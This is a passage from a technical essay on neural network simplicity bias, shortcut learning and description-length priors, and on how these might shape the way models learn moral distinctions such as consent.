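One of their tasks divided ten kinds of image into two groups of five. When the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, μ was 80 per cent of I(F; Y). They repeated the calculation with a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels, because any two fairly accurate classifiers will overlap to some degree, and got 31 per cent. This is good evidence that the early progress is specifically linear, in the sense that some linear classifier agrees with most of what the network has got right. The network's own boundary between the two groups may not be straight.

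They then used convolutional networks of two, four and six layers to explain the progress of an 18-layer network. The shallower networks accounted for its performance only up to a certain point in training, though the stages were less distinct for four and six layers. The researchers left open which measure of complexity is right.

Language models seem to have an early simple stage too. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence from Chang and Bergen that these models first develop a small bigram subnetwork, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. The essay also raises the possibility that networks just learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The sine-wave experiment counts against this, since the network fitted the slow waves first even when they were the weakest. For text, I don't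 think anyone has separated the two explanations, which make different predictions about rare moral considerations that are easy to state.

### Learning in stages

The exponential formula describes a smooth decline in error, but in networks that start from very small weights, the error often stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces this pattern to saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

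They show that a wide network contains saddles at which it computes something a narrower network could compute. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. Training slows near such a saddle, then adds roughly one more effective unit and moves to the next saddle. A function is "simple" here if it needs few effective units, which means few kinks in a ReLU network's function and few attention heads (the parts that select which earlier words to use) in a transformer.

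In a two-layer linear network, the data determine the order of learning. Each direction in the data has a strength s, its singular value, which measures how closely inputs and outputs vary together along it. At first, the weights along that direction grow as e^(st), where t is training time. If two directions have strengths of 2 and 1, the first has grown 10,000-fold by the time the second has grown 100-fold, so the network finishes learning the stronger one while the weaker is still negligible. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of how small the starting weights are, and the moves between saddles are short. A moral distinction that seldom affects the recorded verdicts would have a small singular value, so the network would learn it late even if it could be stated in a few words.

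A network also learns a distinction sooner if the distinction builds on one it has already learned. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that, for functions of d random bits that depend on only a few of them, learning time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where the leap is the largest number of new inputs the network must learn at once. If three inputs matter only in combination, the leap is 3. If harm predicts wrongness by itself and consent modifies the verdict, the leap is 1, so the rule is among the easier ones to learn.

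It is unclear how generally networks learn in stages. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly with a different initialization. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that deep networks are biased towards simple weight structure, but only during the escape from the first saddle. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established that the pattern holds throughout training in deeper networks.

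### The optimizer can change the order

Most of the results above concern plain gradient descent. Engineers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with SGD on images of digits in which a coloured patch also revealed the answer. They then tested the networks on images with the patch colours swapped. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5 per cent of these test images, and the Adam network on 84 per cent. The SGD network's accuracy was 66.6 per cent, and the Adam network's was 86 per cent.

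Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, departs further from plain gradient descent. It adjusts each update so that strong and weak directions advance equally fast. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s, so it learns the strongest first. Simplified Muon takes time proportional to √s, so the weakest finishes first, because all the components grow together and the weakest has the least growing to do.

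This might help a network learn rare moral distinctions, but it can also make the network miss a rule that different inputs share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. The correct answer depended only on the number. They trained one network with SGD and another with simplified Muon on 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but the SGD network also gave the right answers for the pairings it had never seen, while the Muon network memorised the 14 and failed on the rest. A network that learns about lying from novels and court reports similarly has to discover that the two share a rule.

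So the order in which SGD learns is weak evidence about a language model trained with another optimizer.

### What frequency can mean for text

A sine wave varies along a continuous line of inputs, but there is no such line between the sentences "she agreed to the operation" and "she refused the operation". We can instead measure how quickly the verdict changes as we move through the space of the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). This depends on where earlier training has put the words. The closer together "agreed" and "refused" are, the more sharply the verdict has to change between them. In related work on waves, Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies became easier to learn when the inputs lay on a more intricately shaped surface within the input space.

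The other way is to apply sensitivity to tokens, and count how often changing one of them changes the output. For n yes/no inputs, the version that researchers use to compare inputs of different lengths is

S(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped)],

where x and i are random. It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for parity.

For yes/no inputs, the connection with frequency is exact. If we write yes and no as 1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and products of many inputs correspond to high-frequency waves. The average number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped is Σ_U |U| w_U², where |U| is the number of inputs in a product and w_U is its weight.

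Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, worked out the kernel's eigenvalues for a transformer with simplified attention. Among products of odd length, the eigenvalues never rise as the products get longer, and the same is true among products of even length. The exponential formula then implies that such a transformer learns single inputs at least as fast as products of three. The theorem doesn't rank single inputs against products of two, so Vasudeva and colleagues call the bias weak.

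Experiments on ordinary transformers support the same conclusion. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings. Sensitivity rose during training, and transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues also found transformers less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks, although they measured sensitivity by adding small random noise to the embeddings instead of replacing words.

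Part of the explanation may be geometrical. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer fitting a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum, where a small change in its parameters greatly increases the error. How to measure sensitivity is still disputed. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) lists drawbacks of average sensitivity and proposes a replacement based on noise.

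### Moral exceptions that turn on one word

The definition of sensitivity gives no reason to expect transformers to miss a moral exception just because it depends on a single word, such as "consented". Suppose a case has 20 yes/no features. Under the rule "wrong if harmful", flipping harm always changes the verdict and flipping any other feature never does, so the sensitivity is 1/20. Under the rule "wrong if harmful and without consent", flipping harm changes the verdict only in the half of cases without consent, and flipping consent changes it only in the half with harm. The sensitivity is again 1/20, so the exception makes the rule no more complex by this measure.

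Transformers are rather good at learning rules that depend on a few tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned such rules almost perfectly even when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Theory can also underestimate what transformers can learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, should be effectively unlearnable, but transformers learned it at practical input lengths in the paper's own experiments.

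The danger is greater when another, less sensitive rule fits the same data. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues set up this kind of choice for a single-layer attention model, using artificial sentences in which either a decisive token or the majority of several weaker tokens perfectly predicted the training labels. In one version, each sentence contained three copies of the decisive token and five weaker tokens, of which three pointed to the right label and two to the wrong one. Changing one token could reverse the majority but would leave at least two copies of the decisive token, and the model relied on the decisive token. In the other version, the decisive token appeared only once, and 12 of 17 weaker tokens pointed to the right label. Changing one token could then remove the decisive token but not reverse the majority, and the model relied on the majority.

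Descriptions of moral cases may often resemble the second version. One word might indicate consent, while a dozen others give the passage a hostile or friendly tone that matches the verdict. A transformer would then tend to learn the tone, and would misjudge a warmly told story about a patient who refused consent. I infer this from the artificial sentences, since none of these experiments used moral descriptions. The result would also depend on the data, because pairs of stories that differ only in the word for consent would make tone useless for predicting the verdict.

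Unreliable descriptions add to the problem. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines training on inputs that contain random errors, with the aim of learning the rule for clean inputs. For random rules that depend on a few input variables, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true rule. The paper reports that transformers generally fail to recover the true rule in this setting, even in some cases where the data would allow it, though they do learn several commonly studied functions. If annotators' summaries sometimes omit or misreport consent, a network may learn to give it too little weight.

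### What training to convergence changes

Training has converged when further steps no longer reduce the error. By then, every pattern with a positive eigenvalue in the simplified network has shrunk to zero, and the refused operation has its correct verdict of −1. The network's outputs on the training cases no longer show which patterns it learned first. Long training therefore fits the exceptions in the data, along with the annotators' mistakes.

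But the kernel still governs new cases. If the outputs start at zero, the converged output for a new case x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y is the list of training verdicts and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training case. Suppose an eleventh patient refuses an operation, and the kernel value between this case and each of the other ten is 0.099. The formula gives 0.79, so the network approves. It has memorised one refusal and learned nothing about refusals in general. If the kernel value between the two refusals is 0.104 instead, the output is −0.10 and the network gets the case right. A slight extra similarity between the two refusals is enough, provided that the network represents it at all.

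If all ten patients in the training data had agreed, the eleventh case would get 0.99. Learning about refusal would not reduce the error on any training case, so more training would not help.

Real networks also keep much of what they learn early. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the linear classifier explained about as much of the network's performance after the training error reached zero as it had before. But training can also make a function simpler at a late stage. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues studied addition on a clock face, where accuracy on new sums can jump long after the training error has levelled off. They found that sensitivity kept falling while the training error stayed flat.

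*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported a more extreme result, in which trained networks relied on the simplest fully predictive feature and ignored the complex ones. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues note that this contrasts with the account of networks that move on to more complex functions. The two may be compatible, because the linear classifier in the photograph task left many errors for training to reduce, while the simplest feature in the 2020 experiments left none. Moral data would resemble the photograph task if it contained enough refused operations, and the 2020 experiments if it contained none.

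## Is a network's bias a description-length prior?

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical learner that applies a description-length prior to all programs for a universal machine and discards those whose output disagrees with the data. Small networks resemble it in that the probability of drawing a function at random falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, and that every function has some chance of being drawn if the network is large enough.

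If a network had a description-length prior, we could predict which moral rules it favours by comparing their lengths in the right language. Changing the language can reverse the ranking, as it did for wrong and wrong*. We therefore need to know which language a network's bias corresponds to, and whether that language is anything like ours.

### Where the resemblance stops

The experiments replaced Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the network. Mingard and colleagues write each function as a string of 128 answers, one for each entry in an ordered list of inputs. If the list counts upwards in binary, the function that copies the last input reads 010101... If we shuffled the list once and kept the new order, the same function would look like a record of coin tosses. The network never sees the list, so its prior would stay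 the same while the measured complexity rose. (The size of the smallest logical formula doesn't depend on a list, and it gave similar results, so the order is probably not what produced the match.)

Architecture is another difference, because a universal machine can run a program for as long as the program needs, whereas a network does a fixed amount of work on each input. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that this prevents transformers from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well, including some simple recursive ones. The networks with seven inputs were large enough to compute any of the 2^128 functions, so every hypothesis was available to them. That isn't true of a language model that must handle texts of any length.

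A universal machine can also translate its input into another form before it starts, which adds only a short program to the description. A network has to do any such translation with its own units, and some translations are much harder for it than others.

### Sterkenburg's objection

Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff induction explains anything about networks. He argues that any prior P over functions, however strange, corresponds to a code in which a function f takes about −log2 P(f) bits, and a learner with this prior prefers functions that are simple in that code. For example, a learner that gives wrong* a prior of 1/2 and wrong a prior of 1/1,024 also has a simplicity bias, because in its matching code wrong* takes one bit and wrong takes ten. Saying that a learner prefers simple functions is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the code independently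 of the learner.

Mingard and colleagues name a specific compression method, Lempel-Ziv. Sterkenburg accepts that a match between a network's prior and a popular compression method may be significant, but he objects to treating Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's.

Every computable learner approximates Solomonoff induction on some choice of universal machine, so saying that a network does so doesn't distinguish it from other learners. For any learner, we can design the machine so that, within a given limit on computing resources, it imitates only that learner. The learner then counts as a resource-limited version of Solomonoff induction, whether it projects green or grue.

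An approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, which is that its predictions eventually become correct on every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can achieve this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor's predictions never converge to the correct bits. The sequence's program needs little more than the predictor's program and an instruction to choose bits this way. A network together with its training procedure is a computable predictor, so there is a sequence with a fairly short program that it never learns to predict.

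Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff induction reliable. The usual construction feeds fair coin tosses into a universal machine, but many other sources of random input yield the same class of predictors, and with those the connection to program length is no longer obvious. The proof of reliability requires only that the predictor give every computable hypothesis some positive weight.

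I think these arguments succeed against the claim that networks approximate a universal prior, but they weaken the experimental result less. Lempel and Ziv designed their method to compress data, without neural networks in mind, and a network's prior could easily have failed to match it. The prior of a tanh network with large weights matches it noticeably less well. So the measurements are evidence about the network's code, although they don't show that this code is the right one or that it carries over to rules stated in other terms.

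### The case for a shared notion of simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic. They wrote before Sterkenburg's critique, but their results bear on it. They argue that networks and real data are both biased toward low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this shared bias explains why a few architectures work for so many tasks.

Goldblum and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all possible ways of labelling the data. Almost all of these labellings are incompressible. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and that limit halves with each further bit. Real labels tend to be far more compressible. A trained network gives each correct label some probability, and a standard coding method can use those probabilities to compress the list of labels. For most of the data sets Goldblum and colleagues tested, the compressed network and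 the compressed list together were much smaller than the original labels.

The researchers tested whether the networks' own bias was general by taking tables of data on subjects like airline delays and turning each row into a small image with one pixel per feature. They then trained convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in pictures, on these images. The images had no such patterns, but the networks still predicted the labels well. A theoretical limit on their error, calculated from how far the networks could be compressed, came close to their actual error.

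To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues defined a small language of arithmetic expressions built from the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division. The expression (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest expression that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with this complexity, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

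GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, which contains plenty of human arithmetic. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also generated sequences from GPT-2 models with random parameters, and simple sequences again appeared far more often. This test was much narrower, though, because it used ten-symbol strings that repeat a shorter pattern and measured complexity only by that pattern's length. The result shows a tendency towards repetition, which falls far short of a general preference for short programs.

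Sterkenburg's point about codes applies to all these measurements, since the researchers chose the languages. But several codes, chosen for different reasons, give similar results, which is some evidence that the networks' notion of simplicity isn't thoroughly alien. A learner with an alien notion would be unlikely to match Lempel-Ziv compression on one task and schoolbook arithmetic on another. People wrote all of these codes, and none has a short word for anything like grue.

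Wilson (2025) gives the theoretical side of this view in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He recommends a model that can represent almost anything but prefers some solutions to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. The model fits a straight line if the data lie on one, and uses higher powers only when the data require them.

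He then shows why such a preference helps. For error rates between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h | A) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here h is the learned rule, R̂(h) is its error on n training cases, and R(h) is its expected error on new cases from the same source. K(h | A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h given the architecture A. The size of a compressed file containing the network gives an upper limit on K(h | A). The resulting guarantees can be informative. Wilson cites one for a network with millions of parameters, which guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that its error on a standard set of photographs is at most 16.6 per cent.

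The formula is valid for any language, including one that has "grue" as a basic word, because a badly chosen language only makes the limit looser. This answers the worry that the choice of language makes the whole theory arbitrary, but it also means that we can't use the formula to choose between wrong and wrong*. Suppose a rule takes 10,000 bits, there are a million verdicts, and we want 99 per cent confidence. The formula then limits the gap between training error and expected error to 5.889 percentage points. Adding a ten-bit clause about later kinds of act raises the limit to 5.892. Like the PAC theorem, the formula doesn't cover the acts on which the two rules disagree.

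### Green and grue as network inputs

We can build Goodman's symmetry into a network with two yes/no inputs. Let c be 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and let t be 0 if someone examines the emerald before the cut-off date and 1 otherwise. "Green" is c, and "grue" is c XOR t, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. We then replace the input c with g = c XOR t.

| Emerald | c | t | g |
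|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, examined before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, not examined before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, not examined before | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A network that receives g and t has all the information that a network receiving c and t has. But "grue" is now just g, and "green" is g XOR t.

The single unit from the earlier section shows how this affects the prior. If each weight can also be 0, and the constant has the same four possible values, there are 36 settings. Exactly one of them copies the first input (weights of 1 and 0, with a constant of −0.5), and none computes XOR. So if the inputs are c and t, green has a prior of 1/36 and grue has a prior of zero. If the inputs are g and t, the two priors are swapped, even though the unit is the same.

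A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so neither prior needs to be zero. Two ReLU units are enough, since ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This small circuit plays the same role as the interpreter in the invariance theorem. If we put it in front of a network built to take c as input, the combined network can take g instead. The circuit adds a fixed amount of complexity to green in one code and to grue in the other.

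The penalty can be large in practice. The very regular function that never appeared in the five-input experiment is XOR with the answers reversed. It answers yes when two particular inputs agree. So these networks are more strongly biased against grue than Lempel-Ziv complexity would suggest, if the input code contains c. If it contains g instead, the same bias works against green.

Thorn and Schurz imagined an agent that perceives grue directly, and here a single line of code can create such an agent. This limits what we can infer from the simplicity of an architecture. Goldblum and colleagues note that a programmer can write a near state-of-the-art vision model in 280 characters, using an existing software library. Such a plan is too short to contain a long list of exceptions. But 280 characters are about 2,000 bits, and the line that turns c into g is much shorter. A network that starts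 from grue can therefore have a plan almost as simple as one that starts from green.

### An input that never varies during training

It is natural to suppose that a network will simply ignore the date if the date never changes in the training data. Whether it does so depends on how we write the date down, as we can see in a linear model with the score

s = w_c c + w_t t + b,

where w_c and w_t are weights and b is a constant. This time let c measure greenness on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the model call an emerald green if s is above zero. If r is the error on a training case, gradient descent changes w_t in proportion to −Σ r t and b in proportion to −Σ r.

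Suppose first that every training case has t = 0. Each term r t is then zero, so w_t never moves from its starting value. If it started at zero, the model ignores the date and projects green. If it started at 0.3, every later emerald (t = 1) gets an extra 0.3, however many such cases the model was trained on. Likewise, in the first layer of a deep network, the weights on an input that is always zero keep their random starting values. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and would gradually remove the extra 0.3.

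Now write the earlier date as −1 and the later one as +1. Every training case has t = −1, so each step changes w_t by exactly the opposite of the change in b. If both start at zero, training ends with w_t = −b. On the training cases, the score is

w_c c + (−b)(−1) + b = w_c c + 2b,

and when t switches to +1 it becomes

w_c c − b + b = w_c c.

Suppose the model learns the score 2c − 1 on the training data, so it classifies an emerald as green if c is above 0.5. Then w_c is 2, b is −0.5 and w_t is 0.5. For later emeralds the score is 2c, so the score of a bluish stone with c = 0.2 rises from −0.6 to 0.4, and the model classifies it as green. If c measured the harm an act does and t marked acts of a later kind, the same model would classify every later act that does any harm as wrong.

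Neither way of writing the date produces grue. That would require the weight on c to change sign with t, which a linear model can't do. The result is instead a divergent extension that nobody would have proposed as a hypothesis, because it comes from how gradient descent splits the weight between two inputs that were interchangeable during training. Both versions use the same form of model and give it the same information about the date, so the difference between them is entirely due to the input code.

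### Architectures that prefer complex functions

The network's architecture also matters. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random parameters to networks with many different architectures and recorded their outputs over a grid of points. They measured the complexity of these outputs by frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and Lempel-Ziv compression, and the three measures agreed closely.

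Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. Making the layers wider had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every kind of unit, because the signal can bypass the nonlinear steps. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity.

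Teney and colleagues also built a network that has no preference among frequencies. Its parameters are the sizes and positions of a set of waves, so random settings give something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on new data. Some bias is therefore necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't have to be towards simplicity. In a task based on modular arithmetic, ReLU networks fit the training data for every version but generalised only on the one that varied most slowly. Some of the other networks learned all the versions once the researchers adjusted the scale of the signals entering their units.

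The starting point of training seems to matter less than the architecture. In experiments, gradient descent that started from a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, did not end at a complex solution. An untrained GPT-2 also produced more complex text with tanh or sine units than with its standard ones, and simpler text with ReLUs. However, most of the networks tested were small, and the functions that were easiest to examine had only two inputs.

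In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned the response of a unit from data, representing it as a flexible curve with about 50 adjustable points. They trained a network with the curve held fixed, tested it on other cases, adjusted the curve to reduce the test error, and repeated the process with new random weights. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth version of it, very similar to one that engineers already use, and accuracy hardly improved. But when the same networks had to output the class of an image as a number, irregular curves worked better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.

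The results on tabular data are the most relevant to input codes. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. A table may contain an input like the day of the week, where the step from Friday to Saturday is numerically small but can change the answer completely. Learned curves closed most or all of the gap. Giving each input its own curve before it entered the network worked best, and this amounts to learning a new input code.

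Goldblum and colleagues showed that image networks can cope with tables, and that the usual bias is good enough to generalise on many kinds of data. Teney and colleagues agree that this bias works well on average, but show that it is not the best one for every task. These results are compatible, but the second matters more for our question because a moral rule and its divergent extensions all generalise well on familiar cases.

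Their experiments also suggest that complexity alone doesn't fully describe a network's bias. On photographs of house numbers, networks with different units reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. In the earlier study, the random functions of different networks had visibly different patterns that none of the three measures captured. Even if we knew that a network prefers short descriptions, we would therefore also need to know the vocabulary those descriptions are written in to predict what it learns.

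### What fixes the network's language

We can define a network's language as the code in which a function f has length −log2 P(f). P(f) depends on the network's layers and units, the scale of its starting parameters and what each input stands for. The optimiser then changes which functions are easy to reach. A language model also learns part of its input code. Teney and colleagues compare a transformer's embedding layer to their learned input curves, and suggest that a simplicity bias may operate on top of an initial mapping of any complexity. Earlier training on text can therefore change the language in which a model later learns moral verdicts.

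People chose most of the rest, which gives some reason to expect a vocabulary like ours. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) recalls W. V. Quine's reply to Goodman that green strikes us as natural because evolution favoured creatures whose sense of similarity helped them predict things that mattered to them. Engineers have similarly discarded many network designs that generalised badly by human standards. Teney and colleagues think researchers arrived at ReLUs this way, largely by trial and error on images. Engineers also tend to supply inputs that people find meaningful, such as c, and have no reason to supply g.

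This selection is weaker than it sounds because most of it relied on held-out testing, which can't separate green from grue. Buckner also describes evidence that the vocabulary of image networks differs from ours even on present-day photographs. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with small alterations that people hardly notice but that change a network's answer. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on such images, and the networks then classified ordinary photographs well. The alterations must therefore contain features that predict the labels, although people can't see them. When the researchers removed these features from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

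Buckner leaves open whether such features are real properties of things or artefacts of the method. Either way, a network can classify ordinary photographs as people do while using features that have no counterpart in human vision. The theory of description length does not rule out the same happening with descriptions of acts.

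## When does the simplest rule rely on the wrong feature?

A network that relies on features people ignore will agree with people only while those features occur with the ones that matter. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it works on held-out cases from the same source as the training data but fails on cases from elsewhere, where the intended rule would still work. The shortcut extensions defined earlier are an extreme kind, because they match every training verdict. Many shortcuts match only most of the verdicts, and whether more data can remove a shortcut depends largely on this difference.

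Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all three still work. When the researchers changed the layout, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use.

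### Networks that ignored a perfect feature

We can't tell from this experiment whether the network also learned something about shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, mentioned earlier for its extreme result, describes experiments designed to answer that kind of question. Shah and colleagues gave networks cases made of 50 numbers, each enough to determine the label by itself. For one number, a single threshold separated the positive cases from the negative ones. For each of the other 49, positive and negative cases occupied five alternating bands, so a rule based on that number needed a boundary with four linear pieces. Features that needed fewer pieces counted as simpler.

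To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test cases so that it no longer carried information about the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs still ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 complex features at once, and in that case the outputs hardly changed. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

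The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and kept the number of training cases the same, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones.

Another version of the test used pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, all relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

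Shah and colleagues also tried a simple feature that carried no information in 10 per cent of cases, so a rule based on it could be at most 95 per cent accurate. The complex features were still perfectly predictive. The networks scored between 94 and 95 per cent on new cases, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced them to chance. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. On the training cases, however, the networks scored between 98 and almost 100 per cent, so they must have memorised most of the cases that the simple feature got wrong.

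Two common remedies are combining several independently trained networks and training on deliberately altered inputs. Each improved the results somewhat, but the networks still ignored every complex feature.

### How far the result holds

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers relied on artificial data like these because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Harm and consent are not separate in a description of an act in the way that the digit and the photograph are in an artificial image built by combining them.

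The most important qualification is that the result depends on how closely the simple feature correlates with the label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used similar two-part images but varied how often the digit disagreed with the label in training. When it never disagreed, the network misclassified every test image in the worst group of mismatched images, as Shah and colleagues would predict. When it disagreed in 1 or 5 per cent of training cases, the network learned the harder half of the image well.

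Kirichenko and colleagues also tested what the network had learned internally. They kept all its layers except the last and trained a new last layer on images in which the digit was uninformative. When 1 or 5 per cent of the original training images were exceptions to the shortcut, this recovered almost all the accuracy of a network trained only on the harder half of each image. It even worked for some pairings with no exceptions, although not for digits paired with photographs of cars and trucks. So a network that classifies by a shortcut may still represent the right feature. But to use that feature, engineers need examples in which the two features disagree, which a dataset with a perfect shortcut doesn't contain.

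Bird photographs gave a similar result. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 240 of the 4,795 training images showed a bird against the wrong background. Accuracy in the worst group was 73.8 per cent for a network trained with those 240 images and 38.4 per cent for one trained without them. Against a plain grey background, both networks scored about 94 per cent. Both had already been trained to classify a large collection of photographs, so some of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that earlier training.

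Other studies found cases between ignoring a feature and learning it fully. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks use complex features when the simple ones predict the label only within certain subgroups. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), an easier false feature slows the learning of the right one, and the network keeps the false feature even after it has learned the right one well. Longer training may not help when the simple feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), accuracy on mismatched digits and photographs did not rise late in training.

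In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) had some success with these images by training networks in successive rounds. Networks from the later rounds carried much more information about the photographs in their middle layers. He also tried several ways of making language models learn different things from one another, but none of the resulting groups clearly did better on unfamiliar text than a group of models that differed only at random.

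The number of linear pieces also doesn't fully measure how easy a feature is to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated each input from two hidden numbers, one of which predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. When they multiplied the less predictive number's contribution to the input by 64, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models. In an image version, a network relied too much on the colour of a circle when the circle was four times as large as a square whose colour predicted the label better.

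Multiplying by 64 takes only about six bits to state, so it would barely change the code length in a general-purpose code. It has a much larger effect in the network's own code, which the previous section found to depend on the inputs. The choice of optimiser also affects which feature the network relies on. Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to each digit image, whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was dim, plain SGD generalised better than Muon to images without it. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because SGD concentrates first on whichever feature is stronger.

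### The price of a rule in bits

These results raise the question of how many exceptions it takes before a network stops using a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) answers it with the minimum description length principle, under which the best rule is the one that gives the shortest description of the data.

Suppose that two people both have a list of N cases, and only one of them has the labels. She wants to send the labels using as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, she first sends a rule p, which gives a probability for each possible label, and then whatever the other person needs to recover the actual labels. A label to which the rule gave probability q costs log2(1/q) bits. This is 1 bit if the rule was undecided, 0.03 bits if it gave the right label 98 per cent, and 5.6 bits if it gave it 2 per cent. The total is

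J(p) = L(p) + Σ log2(1/p(y | x)),

where L(p) is the length of the rule and the sum runs over the N cases x and their labels y.

On average, each label costs H + D(p) bits. H is the randomness in the labels that even a perfect rule could not remove. D(p) is the excess, meaning the extra bits per label that we pay for using p instead of the true probabilities. (It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The expected total is therefore

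L(p) + N × H + N × D(p).

Since N × H is the same for every rule, the choice depends only on L(p) + N × D(p). This sum includes the rule's length once and its inaccuracy N times, once for each case.

Now compare a robust rule, which uses the right feature, with a shorter spurious rule, which uses the wrong one. The robust rule gives the lower total when

L_robust + N × D_robust < L_spurious + N × D_spurious.

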